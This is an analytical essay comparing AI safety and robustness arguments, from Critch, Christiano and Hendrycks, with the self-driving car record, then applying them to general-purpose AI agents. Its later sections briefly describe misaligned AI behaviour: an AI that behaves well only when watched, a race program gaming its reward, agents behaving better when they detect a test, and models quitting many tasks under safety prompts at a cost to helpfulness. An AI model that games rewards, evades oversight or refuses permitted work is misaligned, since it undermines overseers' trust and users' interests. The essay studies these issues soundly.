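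Critch (2020), in *Some AI research areas and their relevance to existential safety*, defines AI safety as getting AI systems to avoid risks, whether the system is a car or a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). He says computer scientists seldom discussed how their work might go wrong until about 2018, so people who feared extinction gave their subject the more respectable-sounding name "AI safety". Some of them then came to think that the term covered nothing else. He proposes calling their subject "existential safety" and leaving "AI safety" with its everyday meaning.

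By that definition, teaching a car to stay out of road works is safety work. But Critch also considered whether people trying to prevent extinction should work on such problems, and he thought the direct benefit would be very small.

Critch's example in the interview was a car that has learned to drive only in dry conditions and then encounters rain. The car might detect that the road is unlike anything in its training and pull over, or it might learn to drive in the rain as it goes. Critch counts both as robustness, but they have different value to a robotaxi company. Pulling over keeps people safe but ends the trip, while learning to drive in the rain lets the company sell rides for more hours.

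### One point out of ten

In the November 2020 post, Critch scored ten areas of AI research on helpfulness, educational value and neglect, and he called the scores entirely subjective. Helpfulness is how much new results in the area would help prevent extinction or something comparably bad, given that anyone may use them for any purpose. Educational value is how much a researcher with that goal would learn from working in the area. Neglect is how far technical progress falls short of what Critch thinks is needed. The table shows six of the ten areas.

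| Research area | Helpfulness | Educational value | Neglect, 2015 | Neglect, 2020 | Neglect, 2030 (forecast) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Out-of-distribution robustness | 1 | 4 | 5 | 3 | 1 |
| Learning what users prefer | 1 | 4 | 5 | 1 | 0 |
| Training many AI systems that interact | 2 | 6 | 5 | 4 | 0 |
| Limiting side effects | 4 | 4 | 6 | 5 | 4 |
| Making models understandable to people | 8 | 6 | 8 | 6 | 2 |
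| Making AI systems and companies accountable | 8 | 3 | 8 | 7 | 5 |

Robustness shares the lowest helpfulness score. Critch expected companies to use progress in robustness mostly to deploy more AI products sooner. He also thought people in the field rarely reflect on how society works and so are collectively blind to the consequences of what they help build. He didn't expect anyone to neglect robustness, because companies can't sell products that fail whenever conditions change. In the interview, he said there was no chance Uber, Google or Amazon would release products without thinking about robustness.

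Uber was an unfortunate example for Critch to choose, because two years earlier its test car had killed Elaine Herzberg in Tempe. The car's software was not designed to account for people crossing the road away from a crosswalk. Uber had strong commercial reasons to care about robustness and still neglected an obvious part of it. It corrected the main faults within months of the crash, so Critch may be right that companies eventually fix such problems, but his argument leaves out the people who are hurt before then.

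The educational score is higher because of a question familiar from vehicle testing. Suppose people will delegate a million tasks to AI systems, and any one of them could end in disaster. Critch calculates that to be just 55 per cent sure that all million will go well, one must be about 99.99994 per cent sure of each. He asks how anyone could be that sure after 1,000 safe trials in a controlled setting, when the setting keeps changing. Even if conditions stayed the same, by the 3/n rule 1,000 trials without a failure would only rule out failure rates above 3 in 1,000, which is about 5,000 times the rate Critch's calculation allows.

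Rohin Shah, another AI safety researcher, objected to the low helpfulness score using Critch's own standard. Critch believes that technical research helps mainly by showing that AI companies could meet the demands governments might make of them. Shah pointed out that most such demands will require a system to have a certain property, and that robustness is needed to ensure it has that property in every situation. His argument applies well to school buses, because Texas requires every vehicle to stop for them, and a company can comply only if its cars stop in rain, at dusk and after the next software update.

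Koen Holtman, who had worked for a medical-equipment company, doubted that regulators have to wait for research before making demands. Medical device regulators already require a documented development process, audit it, and can keep a product off the market. California's freeway ban supports his view, since the state used powers it already had and left Waymo to find the technical solution.

### What commercial incentives leave out

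A year later, in *Unsolved Problems in ML Safety*, Hendrycks, Carlini and colleagues (2021) took nearly the opposite view of robustness. They define machine-learning safety as research that makes the adoption of machine learning more beneficial, with an emphasis on long-term and long-tail risks. They list robustness first among four main problems. The others are monitoring systems for signs of trouble, alignment (building models that pursue what people value) and reducing dangers in how people use and protect AI systems.

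Driving is their main example of a long tail. They list stop signs that are tilted, partly hidden or displayed on an LED panel, and signs that a driver should ignore, such as those on a shirt, an open gate or a raised toll-booth arm. They also say to ignore a sign on the side of a bus, which is right for a parked school bus with its arm folded but dangerously wrong once the arm is out. Even experts writing about long tails can get a case wrong in a short list. They consider the problem on roads, which decades of work have not solved, "only a preview" of harder ones elsewhere.

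Unlike Critch, they don't expect the market to solve this problem. They think companies have reasons to make systems partly robust but little reason to prepare for events outside anyone's experience. They point to Boeing, which made unsafe design choices in the 737 MAX to keep up with competitors. Two of the aircraft crashed within five months, killing 346 people. This is good evidence that competition can make a company compromise on safety, but weaker evidence about the long tail, because the choices they describe were made under pressure and had little to do with events nobody could have expected.

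Their claim about incentives is more convincing when applied to a robotaxi fleet. A large fleet soon meets a situation that occurs once in a million miles, so managers learn about it and pay for a fix. But a fleet that drives two million miles a week meets a situation that occurs once in a billion miles only about once in ten years, so no manager can easily justify a project to handle it. If there are a thousand such situations, the fleet meets one of them about twice a week, and together they may do a good deal of harm.

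The company still bears the combined losses from all these situations, in damaged cars, lawsuits and lost permits. This gives it a reason to look for general improvements that help with many unfamiliar situations at once, even if no single situation is worth a project. I expect the market to do less well where the harm falls on other people. When stopped robotaxis delay a fire engine, the delay harms the people in the burning building, and the company suffers only if a regulator or court holds it responsible.

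The two positions are partly compatible. Critch may be right that long-tail driving is a poor use of a small budget for preventing extinction because companies will put a lot of effort into it. Those companies may still do less than the public needs, as Hendrycks and colleagues argue.

### Measuring safety against capability

Hendrycks and Mazeika (2022), in *X-Risk Analysis for AI Research*, suggest using measurement to decide whether work is safety or capability research. They use "general capabilities" to mean how well a model does typical tasks, such as recognizing ordinary pictures or solving ordinary problems. They think gains in these capabilities can both help and harm safety, because a more intelligent system can avoid mistakes more easily but can also do more damage.

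In their test, researchers first measure how much a new method improves a safety goal, such as noticing inputs unlike the training data. They then measure whether it also raises general capabilities, using stand-ins such as scores in Atari games or accuracy on ImageNet, a standard collection of labeled photographs. A method that improves the safety goal while leaving capabilities almost unchanged is clearly safety work. If both rise, the model may just have become better in general, and the effect on overall safety is uncertain.

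Hendrycks and Mazeika illustrate this with anomaly detection, the task of noticing unusual inputs. Among ordinary image models, the more accurate ones also tend to detect anomalies better, so a researcher could report a safety gain just by training a stronger model. But some methods improve detection without raising accuracy much, and Hendrycks and Mazeika count only these as improving the balance between safety and capabilities.

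In *Pragmatic AI Safety*, a series of posts from the same year, Hendrycks and a co-author stress that robustness differs from accuracy on familiar data. They note that Tesla had collected enormous amounts of driving data without solving the problem. Making a model resist deliberate attacks, such as images altered to fool it, can even reduce its ordinary accuracy. They give such resistance the top mark of three for importance and the lowest mark for neglectedness, because many researchers already work on it. So they agree with Critch that this part of the field is crowded, but disagree that it matters little.

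Some of the driving research would probably pass the test. The simple rewards that Waymo's researchers added to imitation training helped mostly in the hardest situations. Uber's decision to keep an object's previous positions when its label changed would also pass, since the change matters little when labels are stable. Switching to a stronger general-purpose vision model would not pass. The new model might recognize more odd objects in the road, but it would also be better at recognizing ordinary ones, and perhaps at many tasks unrelated to driving.

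However, the test does not measure how the work affects the release date. Suppose Waymo's next update keeps its cars out of closed lanes and changes nothing else. Under the test, this would count as almost pure safety work, yet it might also let Waymo resume freeway service, which is the effect Critch expects from robustness research. Hendrycks and Mazeika discuss the objection that safety work leads to earlier deployment, but only where it gives people a false sense of safety. They reply that many companies have no credible safety effort yet, and that researchers should be on guard in future. But a justified sense of safety can bring a release forward just as effectively.

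### Critch and Christiano on release dates

AI alignment researcher Paul Christiano questioned Critch about release dates in the comments under Critch's post. Christiano thought Critch might be assuming that developers release a technology once its reliability reaches some level X. Under that assumption, progress in robustness would do little for the reliability of released systems, because developers would still release them at X.

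Christiano found it more plausible that developers weigh several qualities together. In his example, a developer releases a system when the sum of its reliability and speed reaches a threshold. Research that improves reliability then lets the developer release a slower but more reliable system than before. He thought this would be good if developers want their systems to behave in socially desirable ways but are held back because they can't reliably achieve that. He asked whether Critch rejected this picture or just thought the benefit was small compared with other risks.

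Critch replied that he did more or less assume a fixed level of reliability. He considered reliability so dominant in decisions to deploy real-world technology that treating it as the only factor was roughly correct. He therefore thought that progress in robustness mostly made release come a bit sooner and hardly improved reliability at release. He wasn't telling people to fear the research because it speeds things up, but he thought its direct value for humanity's long-term future was small.

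Christiano made two further points that Critch's reply did not address. He found it plausible that the field was blind to the consequences of its work, as Critch had said, but couldn't see which bad consequences Critch had in mind, or why they would make technical progress less valuable. He also thought their real disagreement might be about testing. Developers can check during training whether a system has some desirable property, but the system must also keep that property after training. Robustness research aims to ensure this. He said many people expect much of the harm from AI to come from behavior that developers would have recognized as bad if they had seen it in training.

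### An illustration with invented numbers

Suppose a car's reliability doubles every year, so its crash rate halves, and a research advance adds one extra doubling. If the developer releases the car once it reaches a fixed level of reliability, as Critch assumes, the advance brings the launch forward by a year but doesn't change the crash rate at launch.

Christiano's model also needs an assumption about how quickly the other quality improves. For a robotaxi, this quality might be how briskly it drives. Suppose reliability grows by r units a year, where one unit is one doubling, and the other quality grows by s units a year. The developer launches when the two qualities add up to a fixed total. An advance that adds d units of reliability then brings the launch forward by d/(r + s) years, and the car launches with d × s/(r + s) more units of reliability than it otherwise would. The table sets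 r and d to 1.

| How fast the other quality improves | Launch | Crash rate at launch |
|---|---|---|
| It doesn't count (Critch) | 12 months earlier | Unchanged |
| A third as fast as reliability | 9 months earlier | 16 per cent lower |
| As fast as reliability | 6 months earlier | 29 per cent lower |
| Three times as fast as reliability | 3 months earlier | 41 per cent lower |
| Something else fixes the launch date | Unchanged | 50 per cent lower |

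When both qualities improve equally fast, half the gain goes to an earlier launch and half to reliability. Half a doubling divides the crash rate by the square root of two, which gives the 29 per cent reduction. Critch and Christiano therefore disagree about a matter of degree, and a developer could be anywhere in the table.

The crash rate after launch day also matters. Suppose the fleet always drives 100 million miles a year, starts with one crash per million miles, and continues to halve its crash rate every year. It will have about 72 crashes in its first year and another 72 in all later years combined. Under Critch's assumption, the advance makes all these crashes happen a year earlier. The first 72 then happen before the original launch date, leaving 72 after it instead of 144.

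So even with a fixed threshold, the advance halves the number of crashes from the original launch date onwards, but it also puts the least reliable cars on the road for an extra year. If the developer stops improving the car once it is good enough to sell, the advance only makes the launch earlier, without reducing later crashes.

### What the driving record can show

Waymo's launch decisions partly fit both models. The pass marks for simulated emergencies resemble Critch's fixed level, but in the final review, a better result on one measure could make the reviewers more lenient about another. Outsiders can't tell whether this happens because Waymo hasn't published its pass marks.

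If there is a fixed level of reliability for launch, it differs between companies. If Koopman is right about why Cruise removed its safety drivers so early, Cruise weighed something besides reliability, as Christiano would predict, though to the public's detriment. Christiano's model explains how progress in reliability can make a launch safer, but it also implies that a company under pressure to launch soon may settle for less.

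Neither model accounts for where the car drives. A company can make almost any car reliable enough by restricting it to easy roads in good weather, as Waymo did in Phoenix in 2020. When the software improves, the company may extend the service instead of launching earlier or cutting the crash rate. Waymo has evidently used much of its progress since 2020 to expand to new cities and freeways.

Waymo's crash rates might show how much of the progress went into safety. An early study found 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than with human drivers, and the company claimed 82 per cent in November 2026, after a huge expansion. Waymo seems to have kept roughly the same safety standard while driving on more kinds of road, which fits Critch's view. But within about a year the claimed reduction in the most serious crashes rose from 91 to 95 per cent. If both figures count the same kind of crash, the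 rate fell from 9 to 5 per cent of the human rate, which fits Christiano's view. I wouldn't put much weight on either comparison, because serious crashes are few, the methods may have changed, and averages over several years hide what happens on new roads.

The fact that Waymo's cars do much better than human drivers also proves little, because the company might have set a very high level X for commercial reasons. Semafor published an opinion column in October 2025 arguing that a single human death could shut Waymo down, and that Google has expanded the service so slowly for this reason. The column gives no inside evidence about Google's motives. If the claim is correct, the threat of public anger has pushed level X far above the human level, and Christiano's trade-off isn't needed to explain it.

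Driver assistance is harder to reconcile with Critch's view. Tesla offered its city-street software widely while it still made mistakes in common situations, so reliability can hardly have been the only thing that mattered. Critch could reply that the relevant measure is how reliable the car and driver are together. But better software can make the two less safe for a while, because drivers relax. More reliable software might then increase crashes without changing any release date, a possibility that Critch and Christiano did not discuss.

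Researchers can't directly tell the two models apart, because nobody can observe what a company would have launched, and when, without a particular advance. The next best evidence would be the crash rate for each software version during the first months in each new city or on each new type of road. These early crash rates should stay about the same over the years if companies always launch at the same level of safety, and fall if part of the progress goes into safer launches.

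To have an 80 per cent chance of detecting a 29 per cent drop in the crash rate, researchers would need about 160 crashes before the change and about 110 after it. At the early Waymo study's rate of 0.6 injury crashes per million miles, that would take about 260 million miles in each period, more than Waymo's cars had driven without a driver by May 2026. Police-reported crashes are more common, so counting those instead would take about 75 million miles in each period. Waymo could in principle collect that much data, but the traffic, the roads and the fleet would all change in the meantime.

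### Launching early to save lives

Critch doesn't count an earlier release as a safety benefit, which may be reasonable for technologies that could cause a catastrophe. But people are already dying in car crashes. If a robotaxi crashes less often than the person who would otherwise have driven the trip, research that brings the launch forward prevents some crashes.

The invented fleet has 72 crashes in its first year. If human drivers would have had 200 crashes over the same 100 million miles, launching a year earlier prevents 128 crashes in that year alone. On these numbers, an advance that only brought the launch forward would still be safety work.

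Nidhi Kalra and David Groves made this case in detail three years before Critch's post, in RAND's *Why Waiting for Perfect Autonomous Vehicles May Cost Lives* (2017). Kalra had also co-written the RAND study that arrived at 275 million miles. The 2017 report compares 500 possible futures that differ in how quickly people adopt self-driving cars, how quickly the cars improve and how much people drive. Releasing the cars when they were only slightly safer than human drivers saved more lives than waiting in most of these futures in the short term, and in all of them in the long term.

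Two of the futures give an idea of the scale:

| | Release when 10 per cent safer than human drivers | Release when nearly perfect |
|---|---|---|
| Year of release | 2020 | 2040 |
| Years until self-driving cars cover 80 per cent of miles | 40 | 30 |
| Safety after release | About 90 per cent safer than human drivers by 2035 | Nearly perfect from the start |
| Lives saved by 2070 | 1.1 million | 580,000 |

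The difference is 520,000 lives, or about 26,000 for each year of waiting. Most of these deaths would come after the waiting period, because a later release delays the spread of the cars. Even with an earlier release, few of the cars would be on the road during the waiting years. Canadian Underwriter's *Introducing autonomous vehicles sooner could save “hundreds of thousands” of lives* quotes the researchers' comparison of the 10 per cent rule with two stricter rules, which required cars to be 75 or 90 per cent safer before release. Over the long term, the 10 per cent rule saved more lives than either under every combination of conditions they explored.

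Agreement among 500 scenarios is weaker evidence than it sounds, because RAND says its model does not predict how fast the cars will spread or improve and only calculates what follows from a user's assumptions. The argument also assumes that cars learn faster once more of them are on the road. A heavy tail slows that learning, and a company may be unable to fix a problem right away after finding it, as with the school buses.

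Real adoption has been much slower than in the first scenario. In 2025 Waymo's cars were driving about 100 million miles a year, while Americans drove roughly three trillion. At the national death rate, human drivers would cause about one death over 100 million miles, so even perfect robotaxis would have saved about one life that year. The large numbers in RAND's argument depend on such cars becoming common.

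Kalra herself said that if a fairly safe car caused one terrible crash, public anger could stop the whole industry, and more people might die in the end than if the company had waited. She thought companies should probably release cars when they were between slightly better than the average human driver and nearly perfect. The backlash against Cruise helped end that company, but it did not stop the industry, and Waymo kept expanding.

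RAND also discloses that Kalra's husband was co-founder and president of Nuro, a self-driving vehicle company, and had earlier worked on Google's driverless cars. It says neither he nor the companies influenced the report. The connection is a reason to look closely at the model's assumptions, which readers can change in RAND's online version.

The most serious difficulty is that nobody can tell when a car is 10 per cent safer. Kalra and Groves acknowledge that there is no accepted way to measure it. By the earlier RAND calculation, demonstrating even a 20 per cent lower death rate would take about 11 billion miles of driving. A regulator who applied the 10 per cent rule would therefore be guessing which cars to approve, and would approve some that were more dangerous than the drivers they replaced.

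A wider safety margin over human drivers makes the argument for an earlier launch much safer to act on. Waymo's cars are estimated to have about 80 per cent fewer injury crashes than human drivers on the streets where they have driven most. That estimate could be badly wrong and the cars would still be safer than human drivers there, so an earlier launch on similar streets would very probably prevent injuries. The estimate does not support an early return to freeways, because nobody has published a separate crash rate for them.

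## What the driving case implies for general-purpose AI

A robotaxi company has a commercial reason to prevent crashes, because it can lose its permits after one bad crash. Companies that sell chatbots and AI agents may not have the same reason. An AI agent is a program that uses a language model and tools, such as a web browser or a payment system, to carry out a task in several steps.

### Where markets reward safety

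The Princeton computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor compare four self-driving car companies in *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), an essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute. Waymo was cautious and leads the market. Cruise expanded aggressively and shut down, and Uber, whose safety culture was notoriously lax, had to sell its self-driving unit. Tesla, which they also call aggressive, faces lawsuits. They think safety partly caused these results, and that the threat of losing a license helped.

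Tesla fits this account worst. Narayanan and Kapoor say it remains to be seen how much Tesla's attitude will hurt it, but its sales grew enormously while its customers had to catch the software's mistakes, which they sometimes failed to do. The case for a link between safety and success therefore rests on three robotaxi developers, one of which lost its permits partly because it hid what its car had done.

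Narayanan and Kapoor don't claim that every market works this way. Steamboat operators, mine owners and meatpackers all competed by skimping on safety until regulation made them bear the cost. In social media, TikTok pushed its rivals to rely more on recommendation algorithms, and Narayanan and Kapoor think market forces did too little to align the companies' interests with the public's. They give two reasons why driving is different. People can usually trace a crash to a faulty product, while researchers still dispute what harm social media feeds do. Transport has also had a century to develop safety standards, and in the early decades nobody held carmakers responsible for safety.

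Some uses of AI will probably resemble transport, where failures are easy to see, and others will resemble social media, where harm is hard to detect or trace. Agents could resemble either. If a coding agent deletes a company's database, the company will know within minutes. If it leaves a security hole, the hole may go unnoticed for a year and then look like any programmer's mistake. A chatbot that gives slightly bad medical advice to millions of people is closer to social media, because nobody can tell which of them would have done better without it.

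*AI is Not Normal Technology* (2026) replies to the essay. It accepts that AI's reliability lags behind its capability and that cautious institutions adopt it slowly, but argues that slow adoption reflects the institutions and reveals little about the technology. If AI spreads much faster than robotaxis did, markets and regulators will have less time to punish careless companies. Narayanan and Kapoor acknowledge this risk. They also acknowledge that a company could make a mistake that brings down civilization before the company goes bankrupt, but they consider both unlikely.

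### The march of nines

Andrej Karpathy told the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel in October 2025 that reliability comes in a "march of nines". The first nine is a demonstration that works 90 per cent of the time, the second is 99 per cent, and each further nine takes about the same amount of work. He thought his team at Tesla had got through two or three nines in five years. Around 2014 he took a Waymo ride that seemed perfect, and demonstrations no longer impress him.

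The idea that every nine takes equal work is more optimistic than the heavy-tail model, in which a tenfold cut in danger took 100 times as many miles when a was 2. The two views can agree if the fleet grows fast enough. Waymo's driverless miles increased about 2,600-fold between September 2020 and May 2026, which corresponds to 1.7 nines in that model. This is close to Karpathy's estimate for Tesla, perhaps by coincidence. A developer whose fleet was growing this fast could feel that progress was steady even though each nine needed far more driving than the one before.

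Karpathy thinks production software has the same problem, since one mistake can leak the Social Security numbers of millions of people. Patel pointed out that a human driver makes a mistake about once every seven years, and that a coding agent would finish seven years of work much sooner. A thousand copies working in parallel would take two and a half days.

Patel objected that much of the time spent on self-driving went into basic perception and common sense, which language models now supply from the start, so putting a model to work in a new field might be more like taking a robotaxi to a new city. He added that copying a model costs far less than building a car. Karpathy conceded the point about copying, saying that "bits are a million times easier" than anything physical, but he wasn't sure how much perception and common sense the models really supply. Waymo's recalls give his doubts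 some support, because in most of them the car detected the hazard and still did the wrong thing.

The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dwarkesh Patel’s Podcast With Andrej Karpathy* that ten years is still not much time, and that a gradual transition leads to the same outcome as a sudden one. He is objecting to taking comfort from slow progress, and does not address the claim about nines.

Karpathy later said on the podcast *No Priors* that around December 2025, soon after the interview, he went from writing most of his code by hand to writing almost none. This is consistent with the march of nines, because he still directs the agents. Like Autopilot, coding agents have mostly reached the market as products that the customer supervises, which lets companies sell them while mistakes are still common. They may also share Autopilot's problem of inattentive supervision, since a programmer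 who has approved a thousand correct changes probably reads the next one less carefully.

### Measuring the nines

METR, a research organization that tests AI models, measures how often models complete tasks of different lengths, where a task's length is the time a skilled person needs to do it. A model's 50 per cent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time, and its 80 per cent horizon is the length at which it succeeds four times out of five. In METR's original study, from 2025, the 80 per cent horizon was about a fifth of the 50 per cent one. The gap was wider for Claude Opus 4.5, which METR first measured late that year. Its 80 per cent horizon was 27 minutes, and its 50 per cent horizon was 4 hours and 49 minutes.

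METR's method assumes that the odds of failure rise as a power of the task's length:

odds of failure = (t/h)^b

Here t is the length of the task and h is the 50 per cent horizon. If the 80 per cent horizon is a fifth of h, then b is about 0.86. A model with a 50 per cent horizon of ten hours would then have a 99 per cent horizon of about three minutes and a 99.9 per cent horizon of 12 seconds.

For a task of fixed length, each further nine of reliability requires h to grow about 14.5-fold, or nearly four doublings. The UK AI Security Institute estimated in May 2026 that the 80 per cent horizon was doubling every 4.2 months. At that pace a nine takes about 16 months, or about two years if the gap is as wide as Opus 4.5's. Either way, each nine takes as long as the last, much as Karpathy says. But METR has far too few tasks to measure a failure rate of one in a thousand, so the formula is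 a guess at such low rates. A heavy tail would make the later nines take longer.

An average success rate also doesn't show how the failures are spread. Suppose two agents each succeed 80 per cent of the time on a set of ten tasks. One always completes the same eight and always fails the other two. The other has an 80 per cent chance on every task, so it has only an 11 per cent chance of doing any given task correctly ten times in a row. A company can use the first agent safely by keeping it away from two tasks, as Waymo keeps its cars out of bad weather, but it can't do this with the second agent, which could fail on any of the ten.

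*Towards a Science of AI Agent Reliability* (2026) covers this under "consistency", one of four aspects of reliability that it takes from safety engineering. The others are an agent's robustness, its ability to recognize when it is likely to fail, and the severity of its failures. The paper describes all four as independent of raw capability, so better capability does not automatically bring better reliability. This is true by definition, since an agent can be both capable and erratic, but finding out whether capability and reliability improve together in practice requires measurements.

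### Canaries and earlier lessons

Some people hoped that practical products such as self-driving cars would force developers to solve safety problems before AI became very powerful. The idea came up in discussion of a 2020 article by the AI researcher Oren Etzioni, who made a different argument. He called fully self-driving cars a "canary", an early sign that human-level AI is approaching. His other canaries were AI doctors, programs that formulate their own learning problems, and programs that can hold a substantive conversation. He expected "ample time" to design off-switches after one of these arrived.

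In *New article from Oren Etzioni* (2020), Aryeh Englander summarized Etzioni's article and added his own view that anyone who managed to deploy self-driving cars and AI doctors would already have had to solve limited versions of AI safety. He left open whether those solutions would work for human-level AI.

*Response to Oren Etzioni's "How to know if artificial intelligence is about to destroy civilization"* (2020) argues that Etzioni's article contradicts itself. If a fallen "canary" (a warning sign) means that human-level AI is close, there won't be ample time left to prepare, and preparation could take many years. The response compares Etzioni's plan to funding disease control only after the first local outbreak.

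Chatbots that could hold a substantive conversation were on sale to the public years before robotaxis could cope with road works. Chatbot developers did not first need the kind of evidence that Waymo gathered before its launch in Phoenix. Driving companies have since borrowed from general-purpose AI, as when Waymo used Gemini to search its recordings. So Englander's note describes robotaxis quite well, since their developers had to build safe stops and remote assistance, but it did not hold for the systems that people now worry about most.

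In a 2023 essay for IEEE Spectrum, Missy Cummings drew five lessons for AI in general from her time at NHTSA. She argues that automation moves human error from the driver to the programmer, and that the error stays hidden until a situation exposes it. She also says that maintaining an AI system matters as much as creating it, because a model gets out of date when, for example, a fleet moves to a city with different buses. Both lessons apply well to general-purpose AI. Like a robotaxi company, the developer of a popular model sends new versions to everybody at once, and Waymo's school-bus failures began with a new version.

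Cummings also warns that AI fails in ways that are hard to predict. By May 2022 NHTSA had received 758 complaints of Teslas braking hard for no apparent reason, and a language model may change its answer when someone only reorders the words. She thinks neither kind of system can judge whether its estimate is good enough to act on. Finally, she argues that a precaution that is safe for one car can be bad for the city, as when a car stops because its estimate is uncertain and blocks an ambulance.

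She wrote that a language model may give you nonsense while a self-driving car can kill you. That contrast is weaker now that researchers test agents that control simulated bank accounts, patient records, door locks and traffic signals, where nonsense can also do harm. She recommended that regulators hire people who understand the technology and set limits themselves, without waiting for the industry to propose them.

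### One problem or several

Plaut, in *AI Safety via Generalization and Caution*, treats car crashes and language-model failures as cases of one problem. A developer presumably would not release a system that behaved unacceptably in training, so if the system misbehaves in use, the likely cause is some difference between training and use, which researchers call distribution shift. Plaut extends this argument to people who trick a model with unusual prompts, and to an AI that behaves well only under supervision, where the shift is from being watched to not being watched.

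He thinks more training can't remove the problem, because the training data may not determine the right answer. Suppose a robot learns to make coffee on an uncluttered counter and later finds a vase in its way. Nothing in its training indicates whether breaking the vase would be good, bad or neutral. Developers could add vases to the training data, but they can't add every object.

Plaut's driving example is the Tempe crash, which fits his definition rather poorly. Uber's operators had encountered jaywalkers during testing, so people crossing away from crosswalks were not new, and the software discarded an object's earlier positions by design. Plaut also excludes failures that could have occurred in training but were too rare for anyone to notice, which rules out much of the long tail of rare situations, including spilled oil on a dry road. The distinction hardly matters to the developer,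 because the data contain no useful example in either case and Plaut's remedy could help with both.

He proposes that the system detect when it is uncertain and then request help or do something safe. Robotaxis already work this way. The difficulty in both cases is detecting when to request help, which is Koopman's first condition for remote assistance.

Plaut's group studied that difficulty in CoinRun, a video game in which a character runs, jumps and collects a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level, and the program learned to reach it about 95 per cent of the time. When the researchers moved the coin, the program skillfully avoided enemies but ran past the coin to the right-hand wall. They then let it hand control to a mentor who knew the real goal. Several sophisticated methods of detecting unfamiliar situations did no better than asking for help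 at random at the start of a level. One of the two best methods was to ask with a fixed probability at every step, so the longer the program played, the more likely it was to have asked. This worked only because running to the wall did no harm before the program asked.

Language models have a more useful signal of uncertainty. Plaut and colleagues gave multiple-choice questions to 15 models and recorded the probability each assigned to its answer. In models tuned for chat, these probabilities did not match how often the answers were right. But answers with higher probabilities were right more often, and the probabilities predicted correctness better in more capable models. Cummings's claim that such models can't tell a good estimate from a bad one was therefore too strong, at least for short questions with one right answer.

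If one of two actions leads to permanent success and the other to permanent disaster, no program can safely find out which is which by trying them. But Plaut's group proved that a program with a mentor can do nearly as well as the mentor over the long run while asking for help in a shrinking share of its steps. The proof requires the program to measure exactly how much each situation differs from its past experience, the ability that was missing in CoinRun.

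### Telling agents to quit

*Check Yourself Before You Wreck Yourself* (Bonagiri, Kumaraguru and colleagues, 2025) tested the same idea on agents, giving 12 language models 144 simulated tasks with instructions that left out something important. In one, a user asks the agent to withdraw all their Bitcoin to an address saved in a note. Another language model made up the result of each action, choosing results that made mistakes likely. The open model Qwen3-32B then scored each attempt from 0 to 3 for safety and for helpfulness.

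Each model did the tasks with the ordinary instructions, with a sentence saying it could quit, and with instructions that it must quit if, for example, it couldn't rule out harmful consequences or needed more information. Permission alone raised safety by 0.17 on average. The detailed instructions raised it by 0.40 and lowered helpfulness by only 0.03. The table compares five of the models with and without the detailed instructions.

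| Model | Safety without | Safety with | Helpfulness without | Helpfulness with | Tasks quit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 1.01 | 2.22 | 1.05 | 1.03 | 72 per cent |
| GPT-4o | 0.89 | 1.87 | 1.16 | 0.85 | 58 per cent |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.85 | 1.14 | 1.06 | 1.12 | 19 per cent |
| GPT-5 | 1.78 | 2.11 | 1.96 | 1.91 | 12 per cent |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.45 | 0.41 | 0.78 | 0.81 | 0 per cent |

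The average helpfulness loss of 0.03 makes the results look a little better than they are because it includes open models that seldom quit and became slightly more helpful. The six proprietary models lost about 0.10 on average, and GPT-4o lost more than a quarter of its helpfulness.

Claude 4 Sonnet could quit 72 per cent of the tasks and lose almost nothing, because it had been doing them badly anyway. The experiment also used only tasks chosen for their hidden danger. A robotaxi tested only on flooded roads and closed lanes should stop most of the time too, but those tests would not show how often it stops on an ordinary street. Uber delayed its car's emergency braking because it feared false alarms, which this experiment did not measure.

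Plaut, who worked on the study, also points out that it used a single set of tasks and did not compare quitting with a plain instruction to be careful. The extra caution may have come from the general emphasis on safety.

A more capable model is sometimes much safer, but a buyer can't count on that. With ordinary instructions, GPT-5 was both the most helpful of the 12 models and by far the safest. But Llama 3.3 70B scored below the much smaller Llama 3.1 8B on both helpfulness and safety.

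### Comparing the conditions

Several features of driving made safety pay, or at least made failures hard to ignore. The table sets them beside general-purpose agents.

| Condition | Robotaxis | General-purpose agents |
|---|---|---|
| Visible harm | Usually, though Cruise hid the dragging for weeks | Sometimes: a deleted database is obvious, a security hole is not |
| A liable party | The company that runs the car | Often unclear when a user has approved the agent's work |
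| A regulator with recall powers | NHTSA, and state agencies that issue permits | In the EU on paper; the US has no equivalent of NHTSA |
| A bounded task | Driving, on approved roads and in approved weather | Only if the company using the agent restricts its tools |
| A safe stop | Usually, though stopped cars block others | Often easier than for a car, but risky halfway through a task |
| A human benchmark | Crashes per mile, with some gaps in reporting | Rarely: most scores measure success, not harm |
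| No search for unusual routes | Largely, since the car only chooses a path and a speed | No: agents can find methods that nobody intended |

Courts have started to fill the gap in liability. In 2024 a Canadian tribunal made Air Canada compensate a passenger whom its chatbot had misinformed about a refund. That case was easy because the airline ran the chatbot and the passenger had simply believed it. Liability is harder to assign when a programmer approves an AI agent's faulty code, because the agent's developer can say that the programmer was responsible, as Tesla often said of its drivers.

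The EU's AI Act lets the European Commission ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a general-purpose model. Recalling a model that runs on the developer's own servers could be quicker than a Waymo recall. A recall can't work for a model that people have already downloaded, because the developer can't update or delete their copies.

A company can create something like an operational design domain for an agent. Narayanan and Kapoor recommend giving software access only to what its task requires, making its actions reversible, and adding circuit breakers like those that pause trading when share prices collapse. An agent that can only read a calendar operates within much narrower limits than a robotaxi. But much of the appeal of a general-purpose agent is that people can give it tasks its developer never considered, and each restriction reduces that appeal.

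In driving, analysts can at least compare the software's crash rate with that of people doing the same job, but nobody counts harmful mistakes per thousand hours of office work. The lack of a human benchmark is easy to underestimate, because test results can be a poor guide to performance on the job. Narayanan and Kapoor note that GPT-4 reportedly scored in the top 10 per cent on the bar exam, which is weak evidence that it could practice law. They also describe a program for detecting sepsis that looked accurate in its developer's tests but missed two-thirds of the cases in hospitals. One of its inputs was whether a doctor had already prescribed antibiotics for sepsis.

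The last condition worries me most, because the usual statistics, such as the 3/n rule, hold only if the trials resemble real use. Rare road situations arise whether or not a robotaxi is looking for them, but an agent that searches for ways to complete a task can also create its own. In one early example, a program that was supposed to win a boat race learned to circle and hit the same targets repeatedly for points. If an agent also behaves better when it detects a test, even a million trials without a failure put no limit on its failure rate in use.

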